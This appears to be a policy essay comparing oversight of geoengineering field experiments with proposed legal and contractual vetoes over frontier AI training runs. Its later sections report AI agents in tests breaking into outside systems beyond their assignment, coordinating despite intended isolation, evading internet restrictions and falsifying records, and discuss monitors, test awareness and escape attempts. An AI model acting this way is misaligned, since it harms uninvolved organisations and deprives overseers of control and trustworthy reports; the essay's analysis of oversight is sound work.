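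The verdict was clear, public and specific about what was wrong, but it came about three months after the report it criticised, and no work was on hold for it. In November METR published another report, on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its model development. NPR says this report alarmed people in the field and prompted calls for new regulation. The report had influence, but through legislators and voters, who act much more slowly than a company trains models.

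Harvard's committee could also only publish advice, but the SCoPEx team had promised to wait for it, so the committee could keep the balloon on the ground by withholding its advice until it was satisfied. At Anthropic and OpenAI, the run continues if the evaluators say nothing. To stop it, they have to find a problem, prove it, get it past the redactions and persuade somebody to act while the work goes on.

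The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because delaying SCoPEx sacrificed little of commercial value, while a frontier run that waits six weeks for advice ties up very expensive computing power. But Transluce will spend roughly six weeks at OpenAI, and a company could schedule an assessment before a run, or during planned pauses in it, if it wanted the assessment to affect the run.

### A finding that binds several companies

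Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because a rival might not stop, and an evaluator with a veto at a single company would face the same objection. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way around it in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), another GovAI paper. Under their scheme, evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development, and other developers are notified and pause related work too. Everyone then studies the capability and puts precautions in place, and work resumes only when agreed safety thresholds are met.

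The paper describes four versions of a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could agree among themselves to pause in defined circumstances, or the law could require them to pause. In the remaining version, the most relevant here, several developers use the same auditor and agree to pause if any one developer's model fails the auditor's tests. The auditor's finding would then be a veto even over developers whose own models had not failed.

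This would remove much of the competitive reason for ignoring a bad result, since stopping would no longer give a rival in the scheme the lead. But a company that expected to pass could have to pause because another was careless, and one false alarm could stop several companies at enormous cost, so all of them would press the auditor to set its thresholds high. A developer outside the scheme, perhaps in another country, would gain from every pause.

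Alaga and Schuett considered competition law one of the main obstacles. An agreement among rivals to stop developing a product closely resembles the deals antitrust law exists to prevent, even when the motive is safety. Separate contracts with one auditor would not necessarily help, because American courts have sometimes treated rivals who coordinate through a common partner as if they had agreed directly. Amodei accepted in his essay that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

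A single company could create a narrower veto by contract, without any agreement with its rivals. The contract would have to define the work it covers, for instance any run above a stated amount of computation, and require notice before the run starts. It would also need a default like the one in Sweden, so that the run could not begin, or go past an agreed checkpoint, until the evaluator had approved the safeguards in writing. The evaluator would need a deadline and published criteria, or the company could fairly complain that the evaluator had arbitrary power over its business.

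Enforcement would be harder. If a company broke its promise and carried on, the evaluator would lose no money, so a court would probably award it almost nothing in damages. The company would have to agree beforehand to a court order halting the run, or deposit a large sum that it would forfeit if it carried on. It would also have to give up the right to end the contract or replace the evaluator while a refusal stood, and open its computing records so that the evaluator could check that the run had stopped. Anthropic rewrote its own pause pledge in February, but it would need the evaluator's consent to change a contract like this.

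METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a shared auditor of the kind Alaga and Schuett imagined partly exists. But there is no agreement that a bad result at one company has consequences at the other. METR might not want one, because employees may talk more freely to a researcher who writes reports than to someone who can shut down their project. A small nonprofit that could halt work at two of the world's most valuable companies would also come under far more pressure than Harvard's committee did over the proposed release of a few kilograms of chalk.

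## Governments and the legal power to forbid

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, but a government can impose the same veto on every company within its borders without anyone's consent. Governments have stopped climate experiments in very different ways. Germany suspended a single research cruise while reviewers checked the plans, and several American states have banned such experiments outright.

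### A suspended cruise and a blanket ban

In January 2009 the German research ship Polarstern left Cape Town for the Southern Ocean to carry out LOHAFEX, an ocean fertilisation experiment by German and Indian scientists. They planned to spread about 20 tonnes of iron sulphate over 300 square kilometres of sea. The iron would feed algae, the algae would take up carbon dioxide, and the scientists would measure how much of that carbon sank. Ocean fertilisation is a form of geoengineering meant to remove carbon dioxide from the air rather than reflect sunlight.

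ETC Group and other campaigners objected. In 2008 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Germany, had asked governments to prevent ocean fertilisation until the science was adequate, except for small studies in coastal waters. Germany's environment ministry also objected. On 13 January, with the ship already at sea, the research ministry suspended the experiment and commissioned independent reviews of the environmental and legal questions, including one from the British Antarctic Survey. After favourable reviews, the research ministry let the scientists go ahead on 26 January.

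The ministry had no law on ocean fertilisation to apply. Its power came mainly from funding the institute that ran the cruise, much as EPSRC's power over SPICE came from its grant. But the German review took two weeks and had a clear end, and the delay did little harm because the scientists still had to find a suitable patch of water. In the experiment, small crustaceans ate much of the algae and little carbon sank. This weakened the case for commercial ocean fertilisation, so the experiment's opponents could use the result.

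A Florida law that Governor Ron DeSantis signed in June 2025 makes it a crime to release any substance into the air over the state for the express purpose of affecting the temperature, the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. The law also abolished the state's system of permits for weather modification, so scientists can no longer apply for permission. Tennessee passed a ban in 2024, and Louisiana passed one in 2025.

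Critics tie these bans partly to the "chemtrails" conspiracy theory, which holds that the condensation trails behind aircraft are secret chemical spraying. Florida's law sets up a way for residents to report suspected releases, which will probably bring in many reports of ordinary aeroplanes. The motive for a ban doesn't settle whether it is wise, since ETC Group opposes outdoor experiments for different reasons. A more serious problem is that the ban doesn't depend on any finding of danger, so no finding of safety can lift it. Its scope is also unclear. Harvard's researchers could have argued that they were releasing a kilogram of chalk to study its chemistry and not to affect sunlight, but few scientists would risk prison to test that argument in court.

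No international body has a veto either. Under the convention's 2010 decision, which SPICE's opponents cited, governments should allow geoengineering that may affect biodiversity only with an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. But the decision is guidance, with no penalty or enforcement authority, and the United States has never joined the convention. A 2013 amendment to the London Protocol, a treaty on dumping waste at sea, would bind its members on ocean fertilisation, but by 2025 too few had ratified it for it to take effect.

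### AI law as it stands

The European Union has the strongest powers over frontier AI. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and can require the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

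American law on frontier AI mostly concerns disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, report on each new model at release, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. Another California bill, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney proposed it in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers' safety. Developers would join voluntarily, and certification would help protect them in lawsuits.

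New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's. Illinois has SB 315, which Amodei groups with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation.

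The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, covers the whole country but has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding". A signatory that ignored its own auditor would face bad publicity and might anger the president, but it would face no penalty under the accord.

### A training run in January

Suppose a large American developer plans to start a training run of well over 10²⁶ operations in January 2027. It expects to finish in April, use the model in its own research from then on, and release it in the summer.

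| Instrument | Could it stop the run? | Could it stop internal use? | Could it stop release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No clear power | Disputed | Yes, in the EU |
| California SB 53 | No | No, but the state receives risk summaries | No, but the company must publish a report |
| California SB 813 (2025 version) | No | No | No, but the company could go without certification |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No |
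| Illinois SB 315 | No | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No | No |
| US export controls | Probably not | Perhaps, for foreign staff | Yes, at least in part |

The European Commission may be the first government body to learn of the training run. A developer that intends to sell the model in Europe must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the computation threshold, and developers usually know how much computation they will use before they begin. But the AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market, so the notice mainly gives the Commission time to prepare.

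SB 53 gives California indirect power over the run. If the company's published framework promised to halt training in certain circumstances and the company carried on, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to a million dollars, which is trivial next to the cost of such a run. The company could also change its framework if it published the new version and its reasons, and it can choose which promises go into the legal document. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that a company will prepare one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to.

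Governments' power to forbid is weakest in April, when the developer starts to use the model. California would receive a summary of the risks but could not order the company to stop. European law is unclear. A recital in the AI Act excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A company that kept its best model in an American office for a year could argue that it had placed nothing on the European market.

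By the summer the Commission could demand mitigations before the release in Europe or order a withdrawal afterwards, though a withdrawal would achieve little if the company had already published the weights. It could not prevent a release in the United States.

The US government has already halted access to AI models once, using a law written for other purposes. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic said that US export controls had halted access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. Export controls govern who may receive sensitive technology, including foreign nationals inside the United States, so in principle they could also limit which employees use a model. They do not obviously let the government forbid an American company to train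 a model in the United States. Like Alameda's lease, they gave officials the power to intervene on grounds that have little to do with whether the work is safe.

### Amodei's case for a power to block

Until 2026 Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure laws. In June of that year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the risks had become definite enough to regulate directly. His main evidence was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting security flaws he considered a danger to banks, infrastructure and national security. He wanted the government to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers.

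Under Amodei's plan, a qualified outside body would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a dangerous model's release. He wanted to limit this power to those four risks and protect it against political favouritism. At this stage he said nothing about forbidding a training run, although he added that stricter rules might be needed if models came to resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes.

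Anthropic published a more detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. A federal law would override state laws only if it were at least as strict.

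The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October was much weaker. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and threatened more than $1 billion in damage or death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. The draft barred every other federal agency from halting a model's development, release or internal use, which would apparently have prevented any department except Commerce from repeating the June suspension.

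Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that none of the incidents the leading companies had recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. The harm from the break-in at Hugging Face would not have met the test. A government lawyer could argue that the next such attack might be far worse, but would have to show a judge that the danger was imminent, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

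The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* contrasts this with Anthropic's statement in June that states should keep full authority without a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" at the time, but weaker than a rival House bill.

### The five principles of November

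On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went well beyond both the June essay and the October draft. He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he now wanted a law that reached inside companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, gives a useful list of his five principles:

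1. Companies would assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be government employees or members of licensed private organisations.
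4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models.
5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safeguards required at each, and would block models that passed a threshold without them.

The fourth principle is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human involvement. Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. If the run in the example finished at the end of April, the company could not use the new model to help design its successor until the end of June or July. It could keep using its older models for this, and the law would probably make narrow exceptions for safety and security research.

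The fifth principle matters most for a veto. It would let an agency stop a training run because the company's safeguards had fallen behind the model's abilities, whereas the October draft required a judge to find that a catastrophe was close. Amodei preferred this approach to a fixed cap on computing power and suggested the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the government's AI Safety Institute, as the agency. The approach resembles a stage gate, but the law would apply it to every frontier company, regardless of who funded the work.

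Anthropic has adopted parts of the plan itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company postponed the main training of its next models from November to January to improve security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse, and it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, which suggests how long a company thinks it can wait when its rivals don't have to.

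### The bills in Congress

No pending federal bill matches the November principles. The main House bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It would license private organisations to verify that companies are managing catastrophic risks, and would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix problems early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

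In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill of their own. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, writes that the bill would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and let companies challenge a refusal in federal court. The senators had published no text by mid-September and had not settled how much power the government should have.

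Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place.

| Proposal | What the government could stop | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October draft | Release or use | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or severe injuries | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
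| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Deployment | When a model is dangerous enough | The federal government |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Release | When the government judges a model unsafe | The federal government, subject to challenge in court |
| Amodei's November principles | Training, internal use or release | When safeguards lag behind abilities, or the risk is otherwise unacceptable | An expert agency |
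| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development | From the start | Congress |

The last proposal is the closest AI has to Florida's geoengineering ban, but unlike that ban, its pause would end once Congress passed other rules. The permanent part would still need someone to decide which systems surpass human abilities, and developers would certainly dispute those decisions.

### Whether incumbents would capture the regulator

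Critics on both the right and the left think that Amodei's law would serve the companies it regulates. Hot Air argues that he wants to bind rivals to a system Anthropic has already built, with auditors drawn from an AI safety movement closely connected to the company. It also repeats the complaint that the rules would catch much smaller developers, because Anthropic's sample legislation defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what the largest models now use.

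The complaint about the threshold is mostly wrong if the law keeps the June framework's second test, because a start-up that neither earns $500 million from AI nor spends $1 billion on research would be exempt. The worry about auditors is more justified. Amodei says evaluators could come from the government, and the June framework proposed a system to rate and assign evaluators so companies could not shop for a lenient one. The October draft let companies pay evaluators directly as long as the fee did not depend on the result. A law with government inspectors or assigned evaluators would be a much better answer to Hot Air than that draft.

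Critics from the other side say a weak regulator would make dangerous work look respectable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that nobody knows how to reliably predict what a model might do, so approving models one by one would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". This objection is serious, and it applies equally to the comparison with aviation, since the FAA can rely on a century of knowledge about why aircraft crash. An agency could refuse approval whenever the evidence was inadequate, but it would have to be willing to stop very valuable work because of what it didn't know. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

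Bullock questions Anthropic's sincerity. He liked the November essay but said the company had to be judged by its lobbying, since it had supported only one federal bill, which did almost none of what Amodei now proposed. He challenged Congress to write a strong bill so that Anthropic would have to support or oppose it publicly. Amodei has said he will make such legislation one of his top priorities. Until Congress writes one, Bullock's suspicion seems fair, because the only time Anthropic put its ideas into legal language, in the October draft, the result was much weaker than the proposals in the essays before and after it.

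### Slow laws and an unwilling president

Congress may be too slow for its power to forbid risky AI research to matter. Amodei compares it to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June, then split it into 11 bills because as many as eight House committees would otherwise have had to consider it. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a November hearing on the separate FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was by then reworking that bill, adding disclosure and audit rules for self-improvement, and might go ahead without Obernolte.

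Most of the delay comes from creating a legal power. Officials can use an existing one quickly, as Germany did when it suspended LOHAFEX within a week of the ship's departure, and as Washington did with export controls in June. Congress could therefore pass a short law that gives an agency the power to block risky AI research and lets it set and update the technical thresholds. This would also help with a problem Amodei describes from Anthropic's own policy, where a fixed list of requirements led staff to spend most of their effort on things that mattered little and miss risks that weren't listed. But leaving more to the agency would also make the results depend more on who runs it.

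President Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI as the work of "negative forces", and he usually argues that China would overtake the United States. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each. If everyone voted, they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. They might instead attach AI rules to a bill that Trump wants to sign. Lawmakers from both parties are already trying to add restrictions on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

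Even with a law in place, Trump would appoint the people who enforce it until January 2029. They could leave the power unused or use it against companies he dislikes. Amodei's demand for protection against favouritism has a practical basis, because the Trump administration barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, four months before the export controls cut off its models. A right to challenge refusals in court, as in the Senate draft, would help a company that the government had unfairly blocked, but it would not stop a dangerous model that the government had chosen to ignore.

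States could fill part of that gap if federal law left them free to. In November Amodei asked for a federal law that set a minimum and let states go further, the opposite of the October draft's approach. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and will hold 30 governorships from January. No state law on frontier AI yet lets officials stop a model, but a large state could forbid companies to sell an unapproved model to its residents, and few companies would willingly give up the California market. Stopping a training run would be much harder for a state, because the company could move the work to a data centre elsewhere.

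## What a reviewer would have to judge, and when

An agency with the power to block AI research would still have to decide which work to block. The geoengineering tests were almost harmless in themselves, and most objections concerned what might follow. A reviewer of frontier AI would have to judge both the danger of the research itself and what it might lead to, and the research can do damage before there is a finished model to examine.

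### Harm from a test and harm from what follows

Stilgoe reports that everyone agreed SPICE's balloon posed no direct danger to the environment. Keith and his colleagues expected SCoPEx to affect the climate less than a single commercial airline flight. Alameda's consultants found hardly any hazard either.

The later consequences were much harder to assess. Critics feared that a working hose and an experienced team would make a larger test easier to justify. The climate scientist Alan Robock warned of "lock-in", in which a society comes to depend on a technology it can no longer easily abandon. Others feared moral hazard, or that a few governments would control the world's temperature. The geographer Mike Hulme thought a geoengineered world would have to be totalitarian.

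No panel could measure any of this. Currie quotes Duncan McLaren, who sat on the SPICE panel, as writing only that "we cannot definitively rule out" that the prospect of geoengineering had slowed emissions cuts.

Some scientists wanted an experiment's size to determine whether it could go ahead. Edward Parson, a lawyer, and David Keith proposed two limits in *Science*. Governments would ban experiments above the upper limit, where the effect on the environment became noticeable, and let scientists carry out those below the lower one. Robock preferred a line between indoor and outdoor work. One argument for a lower limit is that nobody asks an airline to justify the climate effects of one flight, so it seems arbitrary to demand special permission to release a kilogram of chalk. Blocking small tests also carries a risk, because a government in a climate emergency might then use a method that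 nobody understands, or reject one that would have worked.

Stilgoe replies that a test is a social act as well as a physical one, because it shows people that somebody is taking the technology seriously and changes what they expect to happen next. He cites French trials of genetically modified crops. Thousands took place in the decade up to 1996 without attracting much interest. Over the next decade, the trials became the focus of a fight that was less about the risks of any particular field than about the economics and politics of farming, and activists destroyed some of them. A size limit would therefore not have prevented the fight. One of the SPICE scientists also disliked the idea of "a bright line", because it undermined the project's attempt to think about distant consequences such as lock-in.

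The SCoPEx committee took a similar view in practice. Although the experiment was tiny, Jinnah and colleagues included societal engagement in their framework alongside engineering safety. The committee also asked for public engagement before a flight that would have released nothing. Even Keith once said that many experiments would have "trivial environmental impact" but "non-trivial implications".

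Stilgoe explains convincingly why a size limit would not end the dispute, but his argument is less helpful for deciding which tests to allow. If research should be reviewed for its implications, computer models need review too. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist, used a model to try to show that geoengineering was a bad idea, and was surprised when geoengineering seemed to work. That result probably did more for the technology's reputation than a test with two baths of water could have. Stilgoe accepts that modelling may need some public oversight. It would be more practical for a technical reviewer to clear small tests for direct harm, and for a wider body to decide on the research programme as a whole instead of reopening the question for every balloon.

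### AI work that harmed outsiders

AI companies can't claim that their experiments are harmless. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking skills, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company used only internally and ran with reduced safeguards for the test.

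In their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and took part anyway. The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records the investigators checked, which should worry any reviewer who plans to rely on such records.

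The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it can't show how common this behaviour is. OpenAI was not the only company affected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside contractor had misconfigured the test environment, which let the models reach the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) reported a further case from its own tests, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic notes that this time the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

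Better engineering will surely help, but it may not prevent every incident, even if the past ones were mistakes in the test set-up, as a company could argue. The agent that got around OpenAI's internet restrictions in September did so after the company had spent weeks strengthening its controls. Each incident involved a different weakness, so it would be unwise to assume that the companies have found them all.

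The damage was limited, but it fell on organisations that had no part in the tests and had not agreed to the risk. This makes outside review much easier to argue for than it was for SPICE.

### Why the finished model is too late

Regulators usually examine a product before it goes on sale. A review at that point would not have prevented the July attack, because OpenAI was using the model only for research. The September model was still in training.

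Company rules have often had the same gap. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and also requires them during development only for models at the Critical level. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers models it has released but only some that it uses internally.

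Reviews before release can also miss the problems they are looking for. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model built for long tasks, it failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests from the failures and then restored limited use.

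OpenAI takes this as support for releasing models gradually and learning from each step. That argument is fair when the first users are a few employees and the company can withdraw the model, but weaker when the first failure affects other people's computers.

The sociologist David Collingridge argued in 1980 that people can control a technology most easily when it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. A training run can raise the same problem within a few months. A reviewer who looks only at the start has little evidence about the model, but if the review waits until the end, a break-in may already have happened.

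The obvious answer is to review the work more than once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. During research, the company can't yet trust the model to behave well, so it relies mostly on closed environments and monitoring. It no longer gives frontier models live internet access during training.

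### Safety cases for training runs

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a specific activity is acceptably safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the idea to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to AI companies and covers developing a model as well as deploying it, so a company would have to explain why it was safe to train the model.

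OpenAI took up this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, during the September pause. It called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". It conceded that AI companies would struggle to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities bring new complications.

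For the technical part of the documentation, the company would check that training doesn't reward cheating, that the model can't get out of its environment, and that monitors would catch it if it misbehaved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should measure how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this would block the work. They should also hide the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that assign rewards, because otherwise a model might learn to write reasoning that looks innocent.

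The procedure is more relevant to vetoes. According to 卜淑情, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissent that looks for holes in the safety case and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team would have to answer it. The case would then go to senior leaders, including a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them could stop the run. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. A newly discovered flaw that undermined the safety case would set off a plan to pause every run it affected. Auditors and the Safety and Security Committee could check the documents.

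This improves on the arrangement with embedded evaluators, because the company has to make its argument before the run continues. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, so none of these is a formal veto in the sense used for Alameda. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, and the July attack happened during an evaluation. A company that followed the guidelines narrowly could have had an excellent safety case for training while the evaluation went wrong. OpenAI's November account covers more stages, which partly closes this gap.

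In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought full implementation would leave the industry far better off than it was, but doubted it would make a sufficient safety case for very advanced AI. He worried about reliance on lists of known risks. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that one layer of management did not hold them all.

### What should set off a review

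Nobody can examine every training run, so a rule has to say which ones need review. The simplest rule counts computation, as the EU and California thresholds already do. OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, required tests at every doubling of "effective" training compute, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. At the time, Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, another forum post, suggests that the wider interval might be unsafe. One important skill, learning a new task from examples in the user's message, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase, so a dangerous one could plausibly emerge over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would put at least one test within a threefold increase, while at fourfold intervals the whole change could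 happen between two tests.

Computation is a poorer guide to what reinforcement learning adds. The model most responsible for the July attack was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, so a rule that applied only at the next doubling would probably have missed it. AiNews reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model updates were already becoming less dependent on major new training runs.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common thresholds based partly on perplexity, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight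 would score 8, and one that always gave it one in four would score 4. Before crossing the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it could still reliably monitor what its models do.

The measure is harder to manipulate than many tests, but it has serious limits. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published scores also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Reinforcement learning might make a model much better at breaking into networks without making it any better at predicting the next word.

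Tests of dangerous abilities address that problem more directly, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that companies typically planned them during training and before and after deployment. The tests may underestimate a model's abilities, either because the testers did not find the right way to prompt it or because it recognised the test. They also do not show what a model will do with those abilities. In July, OpenAI was already measuring hacking skill but had not anticipated that hundreds of agents would use that skill on somebody outside the test.

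Incidents are the most convincing trigger for a review, but they are also the latest. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates Anthropic's three incidents to between April and July, and the company found them only when it went back through its records. A rule requiring review after an incident would not have triggered one during those months, because nobody knew an incident had happened. METR thinks a full investigation could then take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

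A company may also look less hard for incidents if finding one stops its work. Investigators face a related pressure, and Wijk and colleagues admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced some of their wording and redactions. Mowshowitz proposes counting an attempt as an incident even when the safeguards stop it. This would give earlier warning and more data, but companies would have even more reason not to look unless outsiders could read the records. One of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning and might be the last warning. If that is right, a rule that waits for the next incident may act too late.

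No single trigger for review seems good enough. A sensible rule would probably use the amount of computation to decide which companies must report their plans, require a review whenever a large training run rewards dangerous skills, and treat test results and incidents as reasons to review again.

### A training run before the SPICE panel

Suppose a company plans eight weeks of reinforcement learning for a model it has already trained. It will run 30,000 agents in closed environments and reward them for writing software, doing AI research and finding security flaws. A panel like Macnaghten's could judge the plan against the five criteria that Richard Owen developed for SPICE.

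| SPICE criterion | Question for this run | Who could answer | Agreed test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks identified, managed and deemed acceptable | Could the agents get out, would they try, and how much risk is tolerable? | Security staff and embedded evaluators, except on what is tolerable | Partly for containment, otherwise no |
| Compliant with relevant regulations | Has the company filed its notices and followed its published framework? | Its lawyers, and officials in Brussels and California | Yes, but the law asks little before release |
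| Clear communication of the nature and purpose | What is the run for, and what will it reward? | The company | No, but one would be easy to write |
| Applications and impacts described and mechanisms put in place to review these | Who will use the model, and when will somebody check again? | The company for its own plans, governments and outside specialists for wider effects | Only for some dangerous abilities |
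| Mechanisms identified to understand public and stakeholder views | What do the people at risk think? | Independent social researchers | No |

SPICE passed the first criterion easily, but this run could not. Containment is the most testable part of that criterion. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training systems, and a panel could read the results. But there is no agreement on how many failed escape attempts are enough.

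It is harder to establish whether the agents would try to get out. If the company watched 1,000 agents in a trial and none tried, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% would. In a run of 30,000, up to 90 could still try. The calculation also assumes that agents behave the same way in the trial as in the real run and that they act independently, but in July they cooperated.

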